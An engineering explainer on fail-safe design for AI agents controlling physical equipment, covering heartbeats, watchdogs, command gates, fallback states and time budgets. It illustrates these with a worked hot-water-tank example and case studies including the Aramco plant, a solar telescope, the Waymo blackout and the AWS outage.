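# Fail-safe design for AI agents that control physical equipment

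## What does the agent command, and what can go wrong?

Fail-safe design means building equipment so that a failure leaves it in a condition that does little or no harm. In a household boiler, for example, an electric current holds the gas valve open against a spring. If the current stops for any reason, the spring shuts the valve, so nobody has to diagnose the fault first. Engineers have applied the same idea to railway brakes, lifts, presses and chemical plants, and have developed standards and reliability calculations for it.

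An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and sends them to equipment or the equipment's controller. Many newer agents run on large language models, which take in and produce text. These agents can stop answering, contradict themselves, or issue a well-formed command that should never reach a heater or a pump. Even then, the equipment must end up in a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is absent or acceptably low. Designers choose that state in advance for each failure.

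### From sensor to actuator

Industrial equipment runs on a control loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as temperature, a controller compares the reading with a target value called the setpoint, and an actuator such as a heater or valve adjusts the process until the two match. The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged local computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs in a fixed cycle. On fast machinery, the loop has to stay under 10 milliseconds, according to *What is model context protocol?*, an explainer in Control Design by the controls engineer Tobey Strauch.

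The supervisory layer above the controller consists of operators' screens, alarm lists, data archives, and programs that work out better setpoints for the whole plant. It works over seconds, minutes or hours. It usually sends a new setpoint to the controller, which adjusts the equipment to reach it. If the supervisory computer crashes, a PLC can keep using the last setpoint it received.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from both. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a limit. The separation matters because control faults are often measurement faults. Suppose the controller's temperature probe reads 20 °C low. The controller will overheat the process while every screen shows a normal temperature, and a shutdown that relied on the same probe would not trigger. A second probe, with its own logic and switch in the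 heater's supply, would still detect the overheating and shut the heater off.

### Where the agent enters

An agent can join this arrangement at several depths, and the depth determines how much harm one bad output can do. At the shallowest, the agent only gives advice, and a person decides whether to act on it. A wrong recommendation affects the plant only if that person accepts it, though someone who is tired or has accepted the last two hundred recommendations may miss the error.

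One level down, the agent writes setpoints. The PLC still runs the loop and any limits in its program still apply, but no person checks the agent's decision before it reaches the equipment. At the next level, the agent controls the actuator directly, setting the heater power or valve opening in place of the ordinary control loop. In *Agentic AI in OT* (OT is operational technology, the computing that runs physical plant), Krans and Idzikowski (2026) reserve the term "full autonomy" for a still deeper level, where an agent updates the control logic in real time without human intervention.

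The big step for safety is from advising to acting, which is how Russ Ford of the automation company Honeywell distinguishes AI copilots from AI agents in BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026). Ford accepts that an agent may reason probabilistically, but he wants deterministic rules to constrain any action it takes on the plant. Such rules give the same verdict on the same command every time. A command gate is software that sits between the agent and the equipment and applies these rules.

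A language model cannot write to a PLC's memory by itself. It needs a translation layer, which can be built with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. In Control Design's description, the agent produces a request such as "Stop motor 3", the layer converts it into a register address, an industrial protocol carries it to the PLC, and the PLC switches the motor. The translation adds roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, so the agent has to sit outside the fast control loop. Strauch counts the layer as a protection, since the agent cannot get around it and the PLC can check incoming values before using them. But somebody still has to write those checks, because the layer will translate a disastrous setpoint as readily as a sensible one.

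### How far deployment has got

Industry uses the name "AI agent" for two quite different technologies, which are easily confused in the news. A learned controller is a mathematical function fitted by training to a particular piece of plant. It takes in temperatures, pressures and flows, and outputs a valve position. The training is often reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score, usually in a simulator. The controller is least reliable in plant conditions unlike those in its training. A language-model agent is far more general. It can work on a machine it wasn't trained for, using a written description of the machine's parameters. Unlike a learned controller, it takes instructions, and it can misunderstand them.

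In October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that several coordinated agents it had built were directly controlling the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The unit uses a chemical called amine to strip corrosive gases from the raw gas. The agents are learned controllers that run on FKDPP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents and assessed their reliability in it, and then introduced them section by section in three phases until they controlled the core process. It also connected them to CENTUM VP, its plant control system, so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes those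 safety and interlock functions as fully intact beneath the agents.

The initial results were a 10 to 15 percent cut in amine and steam use, about 5 percent less electricity use, and fewer manual interventions by operators. These figures come from the supplier, Yokogawa, which said a detailed evaluation was still under way. Its announcement gives no count of trips or of times control went back to a simpler system, so it is much better evidence of efficiency than of safety. Aramco's statement in the announcement, by senior vice president Khalid Y. Al Qahtani, is about efficiency, sustainability and shareholder value. Engineer Live says the agents can adapt to scenarios outside their training, but Yokogawa's own definition adds "to a certain extent", so fail-safe design has to handle the scenarios they can't adapt to.

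Before Fadhili, a plant of the Japanese company ENEOS used reinforcement learning, and Yokogawa's *Discover the World's First Proven Use of Reinforcement Learning AI* describes this as the first proven use. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written French news summary and so a weak source, reports that the algorithm ran two valves of a distillation column for 35 days in early 2022 and that the plant formally adopted it in 2023. In November 2026 Yokogawa (2026) announced a new CENTUM release that includes "AI Control". According to Le Fil IA, the learned controller now runs as a standard block inside the field controller, and operators follow it from their usual screens like any other control loop.

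Language-model agents have not got that far. Krans and Idzikowski, two engineers at the plant-engineering firm ACS, wrote in July 2026 that most industrial agents were still monitoring equipment and notifying people. They expect tested recommendations to come next and full autonomy much later. *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (Processing Magazine, 2026) describes agents that the automation company Emerson announced on 1 December 2026. These agents help engineers with process simulations and planners with refinery schedules, at a user's direction. Official guidance advises against using language models for safety decisions.

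Company descriptions can obscure how closely people supervise an agent. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) describes Aramco as letting agents act autonomously within guardrails that include a human in the loop, which can mean anything from approving every command to glancing at a screen. Announced projects also probably understate actual use. Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules on how those tools may interact with critical systems.

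### A heated tank

A hot water tank can serve as a numerical example. It holds 1,000 kg of water, has a 100 kW electric heater, and normally runs at 70 °C. The SIS trips the heater (cuts its power) at 80 °C, and damage begins at 90 °C. An agent makes one decision a minute.

Suppose the heater sticks at full power. Warming 1 kg of water by 1 °C takes about 4.19 kJ, and a 100 kW heater delivers 100 kJ every second. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises at

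100 ÷ (1,000 × 4.19) ≈ 0.024 °C per second, or about 1.4 °C per minute.

The water has to heat up by 20 degrees, from 70 °C to 90 °C, before damage begins, which takes about 14 minutes. This is the process safety time, the time from a failure to the harmful event if nothing intervenes. Detection, decision and action all have to fit within it. The water reaches the trip point after about 7 minutes, which leaves the SIS about 7 more to cut the power.

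The 14 minutes belong to one set of conditions, and other conditions move the figure a good deal.

| Condition, heater at full power | Heating rate (°C per minute) | Minutes to trip (80 °C) | Minutes to damage (90 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tank, from 70 °C, no losses | 1.4 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Full tank, from 70 °C, steady loss of 10 kW | 1.3 | 7.8 | 15.5 |
| Full tank, from 78 °C, no losses | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
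| Half-full tank, from 70 °C, no losses | 2.9 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

Ignoring heat losses errs on the safe side, since a real tank warms a little more slowly. But water heats faster when there is less of it, so if a designer budgets 14 minutes and the tank then runs half empty, half the margin is lost even though the control software hasn't changed. Sensor lag also reduces the margin. A probe that lags the water by 30 seconds reads about 0.7 °C low as the water heats, so the trip comes half a minute late.

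This process is slow compared with most machinery. A robot arm moving at one metre per second travels 10 centimetres in the 100 milliseconds that a translation layer may need. With the tank, the agent can make about 14 decisions between failure and damage. One mistaken minute at full power adds only 1.4 °C, so the harm comes from a bad command that stays in force.

### Three failures

The simplest failure is that the agent stops sending commands because its process crashes, the network drops, or a remote model takes ten minutes to answer. If the agent only writes setpoints, the PLC keeps holding 70 °C, and the tank is fine as long as that remains the right target. If the agent drives the heater directly and its last command was full power, the heater stays at full power and the 14 minutes begin. Designers usually handle this with a heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals to show that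 the sender is running and reachable. When the heartbeats stop, the equipment's own controller makes the fallback, which is the change from agent control to a safe state, a simpler controller or a human. A program can also hang while part of it keeps sending heartbeats. That case needs a watchdog, an independent timer or process that forces a corrective action unless evidence of correct operation resets it in time.

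Internal inconsistency is harder to detect because messages keep arriving and each may look reasonable alone. For example, the agent might report that the water is at 70 °C, say the tank is too cold, and request more heat. Or it might order full power one minute and none the next, with no change in the readings. At least one of its outputs must be wrong, but the outputs alone may not show which. An independent monitor guards against this by checking the agent against separate evidence, such as a second temperature probe, and calling for the safe state when the two disagree. Some designs also run several agents and require them to agree before anything moves.

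The remaining failure is a forbidden command from an agent that otherwise works. The agent is responsive and describes the tank coherently, but it writes a setpoint of 95 °C, and the PLC heats the water towards that temperature. Heartbeats and watchdogs don't catch this because the agent is still responsive. The command gate can reject any setpoint above, say, 75 °C, whatever the agent's reason for requesting it. If the gate also fails, the SIS trips at 80 °C.

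A language model that carries out most instructions correctly can still send a wrong command. In *Beyond touch-based HMI*, Hofmann, Kreitlein and colleagues (2025) connected five models to a real Siemens PLC with four adjustable parameters, including a motor speed and a temperature, and gave each model the same 50 written instructions. The models could read a value, overwrite it or adjust it by an amount, so they didn't need to do arithmetic. Three OpenAI models each carried out 48 or 49 instructions correctly, and two open-weight models each carried out 45. The most common error, with nine cases, was executing a tool incorrectly, mainly by dropping a minus sign. GPT-5, for example, raised the speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. In three other cases, a model executed its tools twice, and an increase of 20 became an increase of 40.

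If the tank's setpoint is 70 °C, dropping the minus sign from a command to lower it by 10 °C would raise it to 80 °C, but a gate with a 75 °C ceiling blocks the change. The same error in a command to lower it by 3 °C gives 73 °C instead of 67 °C, which the gate allows. Only a check against what the operator asked for, or what the tank needs, would catch that error. Errors from duplicated commands are easier to prevent by having the agent send a target temperature rather than a change. Sending "raise by 5" twice takes the setpoint from 70 to 80 °C, while sending "set to 75" twice leaves it at 75 °C.

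The percentages do not apply directly to the tank, because the instructions were synthetic, the three GPT-5 models date from August 2025 and newer ones may do better, and the scoring was strict (a model that asked for confirmation before acting lost the point). But even a low error rate produces regular errors when an agent makes many decisions. An agent that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day. At 98 percent accuracy, about 29 of them would be wrong. An agent with a hundredth of that error rate would still send a wrong command every three or four days, and its heartbeat signal would stay regular throughout.

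## What is a safe state, and when is stopping unsafe?

Cutting the power makes the hot water tank safe because its main hazard is heat, and without power it can only cool. Other equipment becomes dangerous when it stops. A crane without power still has a load hanging from it, and a chemical reaction goes on giving off heat after its cooling pump stops. The safe state therefore depends on the machine as well as the failure.

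### Five kinds of fallback

The simplest fallback is to remove power. This suits a heater, a circular saw or a conveyor on level ground. It needs no working software, and a power failure has the same effect.

Holding the last value means the equipment keeps doing what the agent last requested. This is usually right for a short interruption, but how long it stays right depends on the value. Suppose the tank loses a steady 10 kW to its surroundings. If the agent's last command was 10 kW, the heat supplied matches the heat lost and the water stays at 70 °C. If the last command was 30 kW, because the agent was reheating the tank after heavy use, the surplus 20 kW warms the water by about 0.29 °C per minute and damage begins after about 70 minutes.

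A conservative setpoint is a target that the equipment can tolerate for a long time, even if it wastes energy or reduces output. For the tank, it might be 60 °C. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that diagnoses overheating batteries in service vehicles. When the agent's evidence conflicts or a check fails, a supervisor program restricts the agent to monitoring, calling a person, or reducing the battery's load, which is a conservative setpoint.

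A fallback can also hand control to a baseline controller, a simple, verified controller that takes over when the agent is no longer reliable. The tank's baseline controller is the ordinary temperature loop in the PLC, with its own fixed setpoint. Users may not notice the change, since the water stays hot. But the baseline controller needs a working temperature probe, so it can't help if the probe has failed.

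Finally, the equipment can hand control to a human. People can deal with situations that no designer foresaw, but they are slow, and they may know little about what the agent was doing.

Designers often chain these fallbacks. The tank's heater could stay at its last power setting for two minutes, and then the PLC could keep the tank at 60 °C. If the probe failed at any point, the heater would shut off.

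### Valves, stops and machines that must keep going

Many industrial valves work like the boiler's gas valve, but compressed air holds back the spring instead of an electric current. If the air supply fails, the spring pushes the valve to a fixed position. Engineers usually make a fuel valve fail closed and a cooling-water valve fail open. If fully opening or closing a valve would upset the process, they can make it fail in place by trapping the air in its actuator, although the valve may drift as the air leaks out.

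The spring acts only when the air or the signal is lost. If an agent commands a fuel valve fully open, the air supply is still working, so the valve opens. An SIS can override that command using an electrically operated vent in the air line. When the SIS cuts the current to the vent, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve, whatever the agent or the controller is commanding.

The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the actuators at once, and the machine coasts or its brakes halt it. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the machine under control and then lose power. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on so that the motors can hold a position. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1. A category 1 stop can sometimes end the danger sooner. For example, a heavy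 centrifuge may coast for minutes after its power is cut, while its motor could have braked it much faster. If an agent stops communicating but the drives still work properly, a category 2 stop may be enough.

All these stops work only if the machine can suspend its job. An airliner in flight can't, so its flight controls are fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. This requires duplicate equipment that the same fault won't disable. Some machines need to keep working only briefly, such as a driverless car on a motorway, which has to keep steering and braking until it reaches a place where it can stop. The backup doesn't have to be a second AI agent if a baseline controller can do the job tolerably.

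### Choosing the state

A designer can compare possible safe states by asking four questions about each:

1. What energy remains in the equipment, as heat, pressure, height, motion or unreacted chemicals?
2. Which way does the process drift if nobody acts?
3. How long can the equipment stay in this state before a new hazard appears?
4. Who or what depends on the equipment running?

The answers should cover each failure separately, since a state that suits a lost network may not suit a lost sensor.

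With its heater off, the tank cools, moving further below the 90 °C at which damage begins. At a loss of 10 kW, it cools by about 0.14 °C per minute and takes roughly 70 minutes to fall from 70 °C to 60 °C, a common minimum for stored hot water because legionella bacteria can grow in cooler water. If the tank supplies a hospital's taps, cutting the heater is therefore a good response for only about an hour. If only the agent has failed, the PLC should keep the water hot, but if the probe has failed, the heater should go off and someone should come to repair the probe.

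By contrast, an exothermic reactor, one whose reaction gives off heat, heats up if its cooling stops. Suppose its contents store heat like the tank's 1,000 kg of water, the reaction releases 50 kW, which the cooling system normally removes, and the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, a common rule of thumb. If a general power cut stops the cooling, the first 10 °C of warming takes about 10 minutes, the next 10 °C takes 5, and the next takes 2.5. In the safe state, therefore, the reactant feed is off while the coolant and stirrer keep running on backup power. This may not be enough if a lot of unreacted material has built up, so some reactors also have a supply of a chemical that halts the reaction.

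Whether a ventilation fan can safely stop depends on what it is clearing. Charging lead-acid batteries gives off hydrogen, which can burn once it makes up about 4 percent of the air. If the batteries in a sealed 100 m³ room release 0.5 m³ of hydrogen an hour, it reaches 1 percent two hours after the fan stops. If the agent stops controlling the fan, the fan should keep running at a fixed speed, and if the fan itself fails, the charger should switch off. In a fire, however, a running fan can supply air to the flames and spread smoke, so a fire alarm may have to override this fallback and stop the fan.

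If a robot arm loses power while holding a load, the arm can fall or drop the load. Many arms have spring-applied brakes that lock the joints when the power goes. Spring-closed jaws also keep their grip without power, but a suction cup lets go as its vacuum leaks away, so a category 0 stop that also shuts off the vacuum pump would drop the load. A better fallback is to use a category 1 stop for the joints and keep the gripper on its own supply, or to set the load down first if there is time. Locked brakes can also keep someone pinned by the arm, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes.

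### A telescope with four levels of fallback

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of fallbacks for a solar telescope at Ganyu in China, which language-model agents began running in April 2026. Three agents assess image quality, clouds and the Sun's active regions. A central language model, reached over the network, combines their reports and chooses what to observe.

| Level | What makes the decisions | Reported response | Evidence |
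|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote language model | Under 5 s from written command to execution | In use, but most validation used archived data |
| 1 | Local language model, using plain data summaries from the three agents | Summaries in under 100 ms; no time for the model | Summary time measured; local model not benchmarked |
| 2 | The telescope's earlier rule-based system | Under 500 ms | 2.5 years of operation before the agents |
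| 3 | Human observer | None | No test reported |

A monitoring program keeps checking whether the remote model is responding. After three consecutive failures, each with a five-second timeout, the system drops to Level 1. The switch takes less than 60 seconds and doesn't require a restart. A minute's delay hardly matters for routine images of the Sun, but the telescope could miss about 30 frames during a flare, when it is meant to take a picture every two seconds.

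Like a heartbeat signal, this check can't detect bad decisions that arrive on time. The telescope relies on limits in its software, electronics and mechanics to guard against those. If the language model can't interpret a written instruction, the telescope does nothing and returns an error. Doing nothing is an acceptable safe state here because it usually results only in a lost observation.

Tong and colleagues argue that the system can never become less capable than the old automation. This is convincing for Level 2, which is the old automation, but much less so for Level 1, which uses a local model. Nobody has yet compared the local model with the remote one, and the station still lacked the graphics hardware to do so. A poor local model could schedule observations worse than the old rules would, and it would keep control as long as it kept responding. Until someone has tested it, dropping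 straight to Level 2 would be safer.

The remote connection was only for the validation phase. The finished system is to run on an isolated network with the local model as its everyday controller, although that model is the least-tested part of the fallback chain.

### Returning to local rules in data centres

Google had already used conventional automation as a fallback in its data-centre cooling, though with a learned controller and not a language model. In 2016 its AI only gave recommendations, but by August 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes, the cloud-based system took readings from thousands of sensors and chose a set of actions, and the local control system checked them before carrying them out.

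If the AI broke a safety constraint, the plant moved automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control back to the site's existing rules at any time. The designers made the transfer gradual to avoid sudden changes in the plant. They also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which reduced the energy savings. Gamble and Gao reported average savings of about 30 percent, but not how often the fallback had operated or how well the transfers went.

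Gao later co-founded Phaidra, a company that sells similar controls. Phaidra's *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024) lists the events that return a plant to local control: a lost connection, drifting sensors, wrongly configured constraints or a detected cyberattack. It is a vendor's description and contains no test results. Local control works well after a lost connection because the local controller doesn't need the cloud. It is less effective against sensor drift, since a local controller that reads the same sensor gets the same wrong readings.

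Phaidra also expects operators to loosen the AI's constraints as they gain confidence, and predicts that plants will need less spare equipment. Both changes could weaken the fallback. The local rules must be able to recover the plant from any condition the AI might leave it in, and looser constraints allow more of these conditions. The rules may also rely on spare chillers that the plant no longer has. Operators should retest the transfer whenever they widen the AI's range or remove equipment.

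### When a whole fleet stops

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do. This is a reasonable fallback for one car on a quiet street, but when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis needed help during the same few hours.

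The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for a reply. The remote worker advises the car but does not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

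According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals went dark as early as noon without notable trouble for the cars. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above usual and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. The count includes stops for ordinary congestion and other causes, so it overstates the number at dark signals. In over 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

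The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gave a harsher account after a hearing in March 2026. It reported that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. SFCTA counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this figure seems to count stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

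Remote help works while the cars' problems are independent, but the power cut caused problems for many cars at once and turned a small team of helpers into a bottleneck. Suppose 20 workers can each answer one request a minute. The queue stays short at 15 requests a minute, but at 30 it grows by 10 every minute. After 20 minutes, a newly stopped car has 200 others ahead of it and waits 10 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures.

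Waymo has since added an alarm for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. These measures suit a power cut, but an earthquake could produce a surge of different questions. Koopman says in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings of George Mason University calls for rules on remote operations, with a backup for catastrophic failures. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing them may require moving particular cars first. Software that treats each car separately may not find the right order. The cars could also have a second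 fallback for unanswered requests that doesn't depend on a remote worker, such as pulling out of the traffic lane.

A stopped car also can't wait indefinitely. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. But making the cars proceed more readily is also risky. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes a November 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Police also had to direct traffic by hand during the blackout, and a car that simply treats a dark signal as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's instructions.

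### When the cloud disappears

A device whose controller is in the cloud can lose it during an outage like the one at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a timing error in the software that maintains network addresses. A delayed program overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one, and a clean-up program then deleted the old set. This left the database service DynamoDB, which many other services depended on, with no address at its Northern Virginia site. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours in total.

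The affected products included Eight Sleep's heated and cooled mattress toppers, whose temperature a cloud-based algorithm regulates. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* records reports that beds stayed stuck at their previous settings, which amounts to holding the last value. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quoted a user's post saying that one side of the bed had set itself to 110 °F (43 °C) and wouldn't turn down. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that another user had to unplug the bed. These are users' reports, and nobody has published measurements of the beds. The company's chief executive apologised and confirmed that the outage had disrupted some users' sleep.

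Eight Sleep started sending out a fix the next day. Its *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes a backup mode in which the phone app controls the bed over Bluetooth when the cloud or Wi-Fi is down. Users can change the temperature, flatten the base or switch the bed off. This restores local control to someone who is awake, but a bed that moves to a mild temperature by itself when the cloud stops responding would better protect someone who is asleep.

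Automatic fallback also made part of the AWS outage worse. A program checked the machines that distribute network traffic and removed any that failed. During the recovery, the program began using new servers before their network settings had arrived, so some healthy machines failed its checks. The false alarms overloaded the program, and another automatic fallback then took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers switched that fallback off at 9:36 am to restore the capacity. AWS's remedy is to limit how much capacity the fallback can remove. A similar limit for a fleet of robots would cap how many could stop on a single unconfirmed alarm, though any robot with direct evidence of danger would still have to stop.

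AWS's customer support site had a different gap in its fallback. The site moved to another region as planned, and its designers had built it to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass didn't operate and the site locked out legitimate users. Similarly, a fallback that waits for an agent's heartbeats to stop won't operate if the agent malfunctions but keeps sending them.

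### Handing over to people who aren't ready

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The July 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without automatic stall protection. In a stall, the wings meet the air too steeply to produce enough lift. The automation had detected a real sensor fault and handed control to the pilots, as its designers intended.

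The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the system rejected the data as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the data became valid again and the warning came back. The crew had to take over when the instruments were least reliable, and the warnings could then mislead them about which actions were helping.

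The BEA found that surprise had played a large part, and that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. It recommended such training, more practice with surprise in simulators, and a study of whether to show pilots the angle at which the wing meets the air. The established drill for unreliable airspeed uses a conservative setpoint, a known nose angle and engine thrust that give a safe speed without any speed reading. An automatic system that held those settings for a while would give a crew time to work out what had failed.

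Designers of AI agents can treat a handover as a task with a deadline. The equipment has to stay safe while a person notices the alarm, works out what is wrong and acts, and in a fleet, while that person deals with earlier calls. Suppose the tank's heater sticks at full power and an operator needs two minutes to notice, five to find the cause and three to reach the isolating switch. Those 10 minutes fit within the 14 available when the tank is full, but not within the 7 available when it is half full. The heater should therefore cut out automatically, so that the tank is already cooling when the operator is called. The alarm should show what the agent last commanded, which readings are suspect and how much time remains. Operators also need regular practice at running the plant by hand, because they get few chances to do it when an agent works well for months.

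## How does equipment notice that the agent has gone silent?

The equipment has to trigger its automatic fallback when messages from the agent stop arriving, because a crashed agent can't report its own crash and a broken cable can't transmit a warning.

### What a heartbeat contains

A heartbeat from the agent's computer to the tank's PLC could work like this:

1. The agent's computer sends a short message at a fixed interval, say every second.
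2. Each message carries a sequence number one higher than the last. The PLC ignores any message whose number isn't new, so a faulty network device that keeps repeating an old message can't keep the heater on.
3. Each message also carries a timestamp. A message can wait in a queue for two minutes and still have the next number in the sequence, but its timestamp shows how old it is.
4. When the PLC accepts a message, it restarts a timer.
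5. If the timer reaches the timeout, say three seconds, the PLC starts the fallback without waiting for instructions.

Timestamps work only if the two clocks agree. If the sender's clock is two minutes fast, a message that is two minutes old looks new. To avoid this problem, the PLC can send numbers that the agent's computer has to return, and time each round trip on the PLC's clock.

The timer has to run in the PLC or other hardware next to the heater. If it ran on a cloud server, a broken cable that cut off the agent would also block the server's command to switch off the heater. Polling (regularly asking the agent for a reply) also works, as at the solar telescope, but the polling program must run on the equipment's side of the network.

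### The time budget

The process sets an upper limit on the timeout. After the last message arrives, the heater can go on heating until the timeout runs out, the PLC next checks its timer, and the switch and heater respond. All of this has to fit within the process safety time:

timeout + checking delay + actuation time + margin ≤ process safety time

If the agent makes one decision a minute, a 150-second timeout spans two and a half decision intervals. At full power, the water warms by about 3.6 °C in that time, from 70 °C to 73.6 °C. Suppose the PLC checks the timer once a second, the switch takes another second, and the heating element gives off its remaining heat over 10 seconds. The total, including the timeout, is 162 seconds.

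The designer should plan for the half-full tank, which has a process safety time of 7 minutes. A common rule of thumb is that the protection can take up to half of that time, or 210 seconds. The 162 seconds are within that limit by 48 seconds.

Even so, the SIS will sometimes act first. If the half-full tank starts at 75 °C, the highest setpoint the command gate allows, full power heats it to the 80 °C trip point in 105 seconds. The tank is still safe, but it may stay unheated until someone resets the trip. To avoid this, the designer could shorten the timeout to about 90 seconds or stop the agent from ordering full power when the water is hot.

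### How long agents take to reply

The timeout also has to be longer than the agent's normal reply time. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) measured a language model's reply times as it controlled two small laboratory heaters, a setup similar to a small version of the tank. They aimed a fan at one heater to imitate a fault and asked the model to keep the average temperature of the two at a target. On the physical rig they used GPT-3.5, a cloud model that OpenAI introduced in 2022.

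The model proposed a power for each heater, between 0 and 0.3 watts, to run for 30 seconds. Other agents checked that the powers were within limits and would bring the average temperature closer to the target. If either check failed, they requested a correction. After a fixed number of attempts, the system applied the best proposal it had.

Over 53 timings on the rig, decisions took 34 seconds on average and ranged from 11 to 73 seconds. The average was longer than the 30 seconds the model was planning for. During each decision, the heaters kept running on the old command, so the temperatures drifted away from those the model was using. Vyas and Mercangöz believe this mismatch confused the model and caused more corrections, which slowed its decisions further. In a simulation that they paused while the model planned, decisions averaged 12 seconds, although one took 93. On the rig, the model's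 average temperature error was about 35 percent larger than a conventional controller's.

Newer models answer a single request much faster, but a complete decision can still take half a minute or more. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025) plan responses to faults in two simulated plants. Each model call took about 2 to 3 seconds, but whole runs averaged 33 to 52 seconds because the system also looked up plant data, simulated each proposal and sometimes sent it back. If no acceptable plan emerged within a time limit, a safety system was to take over.

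The most capable models can be slow too. In *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly on 74 tasks, and its median time from an observation to the next action was 31.9 seconds. For a quarter of the tasks, the typical delay was above 46.8 seconds. A specialised robot model took 0.11 seconds. Each of Astra's actions was a numerical target, such as a position for the arm, so a robot can finish the movement and wait, whereas a heater left at full power keeps heating until the next command.

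A delayed decision can cause a task to fail if objects keep moving in the meantime. In simulated tasks of this kind, *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) reports that the robot completed about 88 percent with up to five times the normal delay, 52 percent at ten times and 28 percent at twenty times. The design includes a simple local controller that moves the robot while a decision is pending. But when that controller shared a chip with a language model whose calculations it couldn't interrupt, it missed 74 percent of its deadlines. A fallback controller on the agent's own processor can therefore be late for the same reason as the agent.

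Designers also need to time the whole path from sensor to equipment. In a vehicle field test, *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the AI model took 1.03 seconds to produce a plan, but no plan reached the controller in less than 1.40 seconds, because the system also had to process the camera image and the model's output. A new plan arrived about every 1.5 seconds, so the camera image behind each plan was about 3 seconds old by the time the next plan replaced it. A vehicle moving at 5 metres per second would travel 15 metres in that time.

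For this reason, an agent's command should carry both the time it was sent and the time of the sensor readings it was based on. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) includes the same delay in its mathematical model, in which a fast local controller runs continuously and the language model occasionally adjusts its parameters. If the local loop is stable and the language model's errors are bounded, the system stays within a certain distance of its target. That distance grows with the size of the errors and the time between the language model's decisions.

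### Late replies and spurious trips

A spurious trip is a fallback triggered when nothing dangerous is happening, and a late reply can cause one. Suppose the agent makes 1,440 decisions a day and the PLC falls back whenever a single reply misses a one-minute deadline. If 0.1 percent of replies are late, that causes about 1.4 spurious trips a day (1,440 × 0.001).

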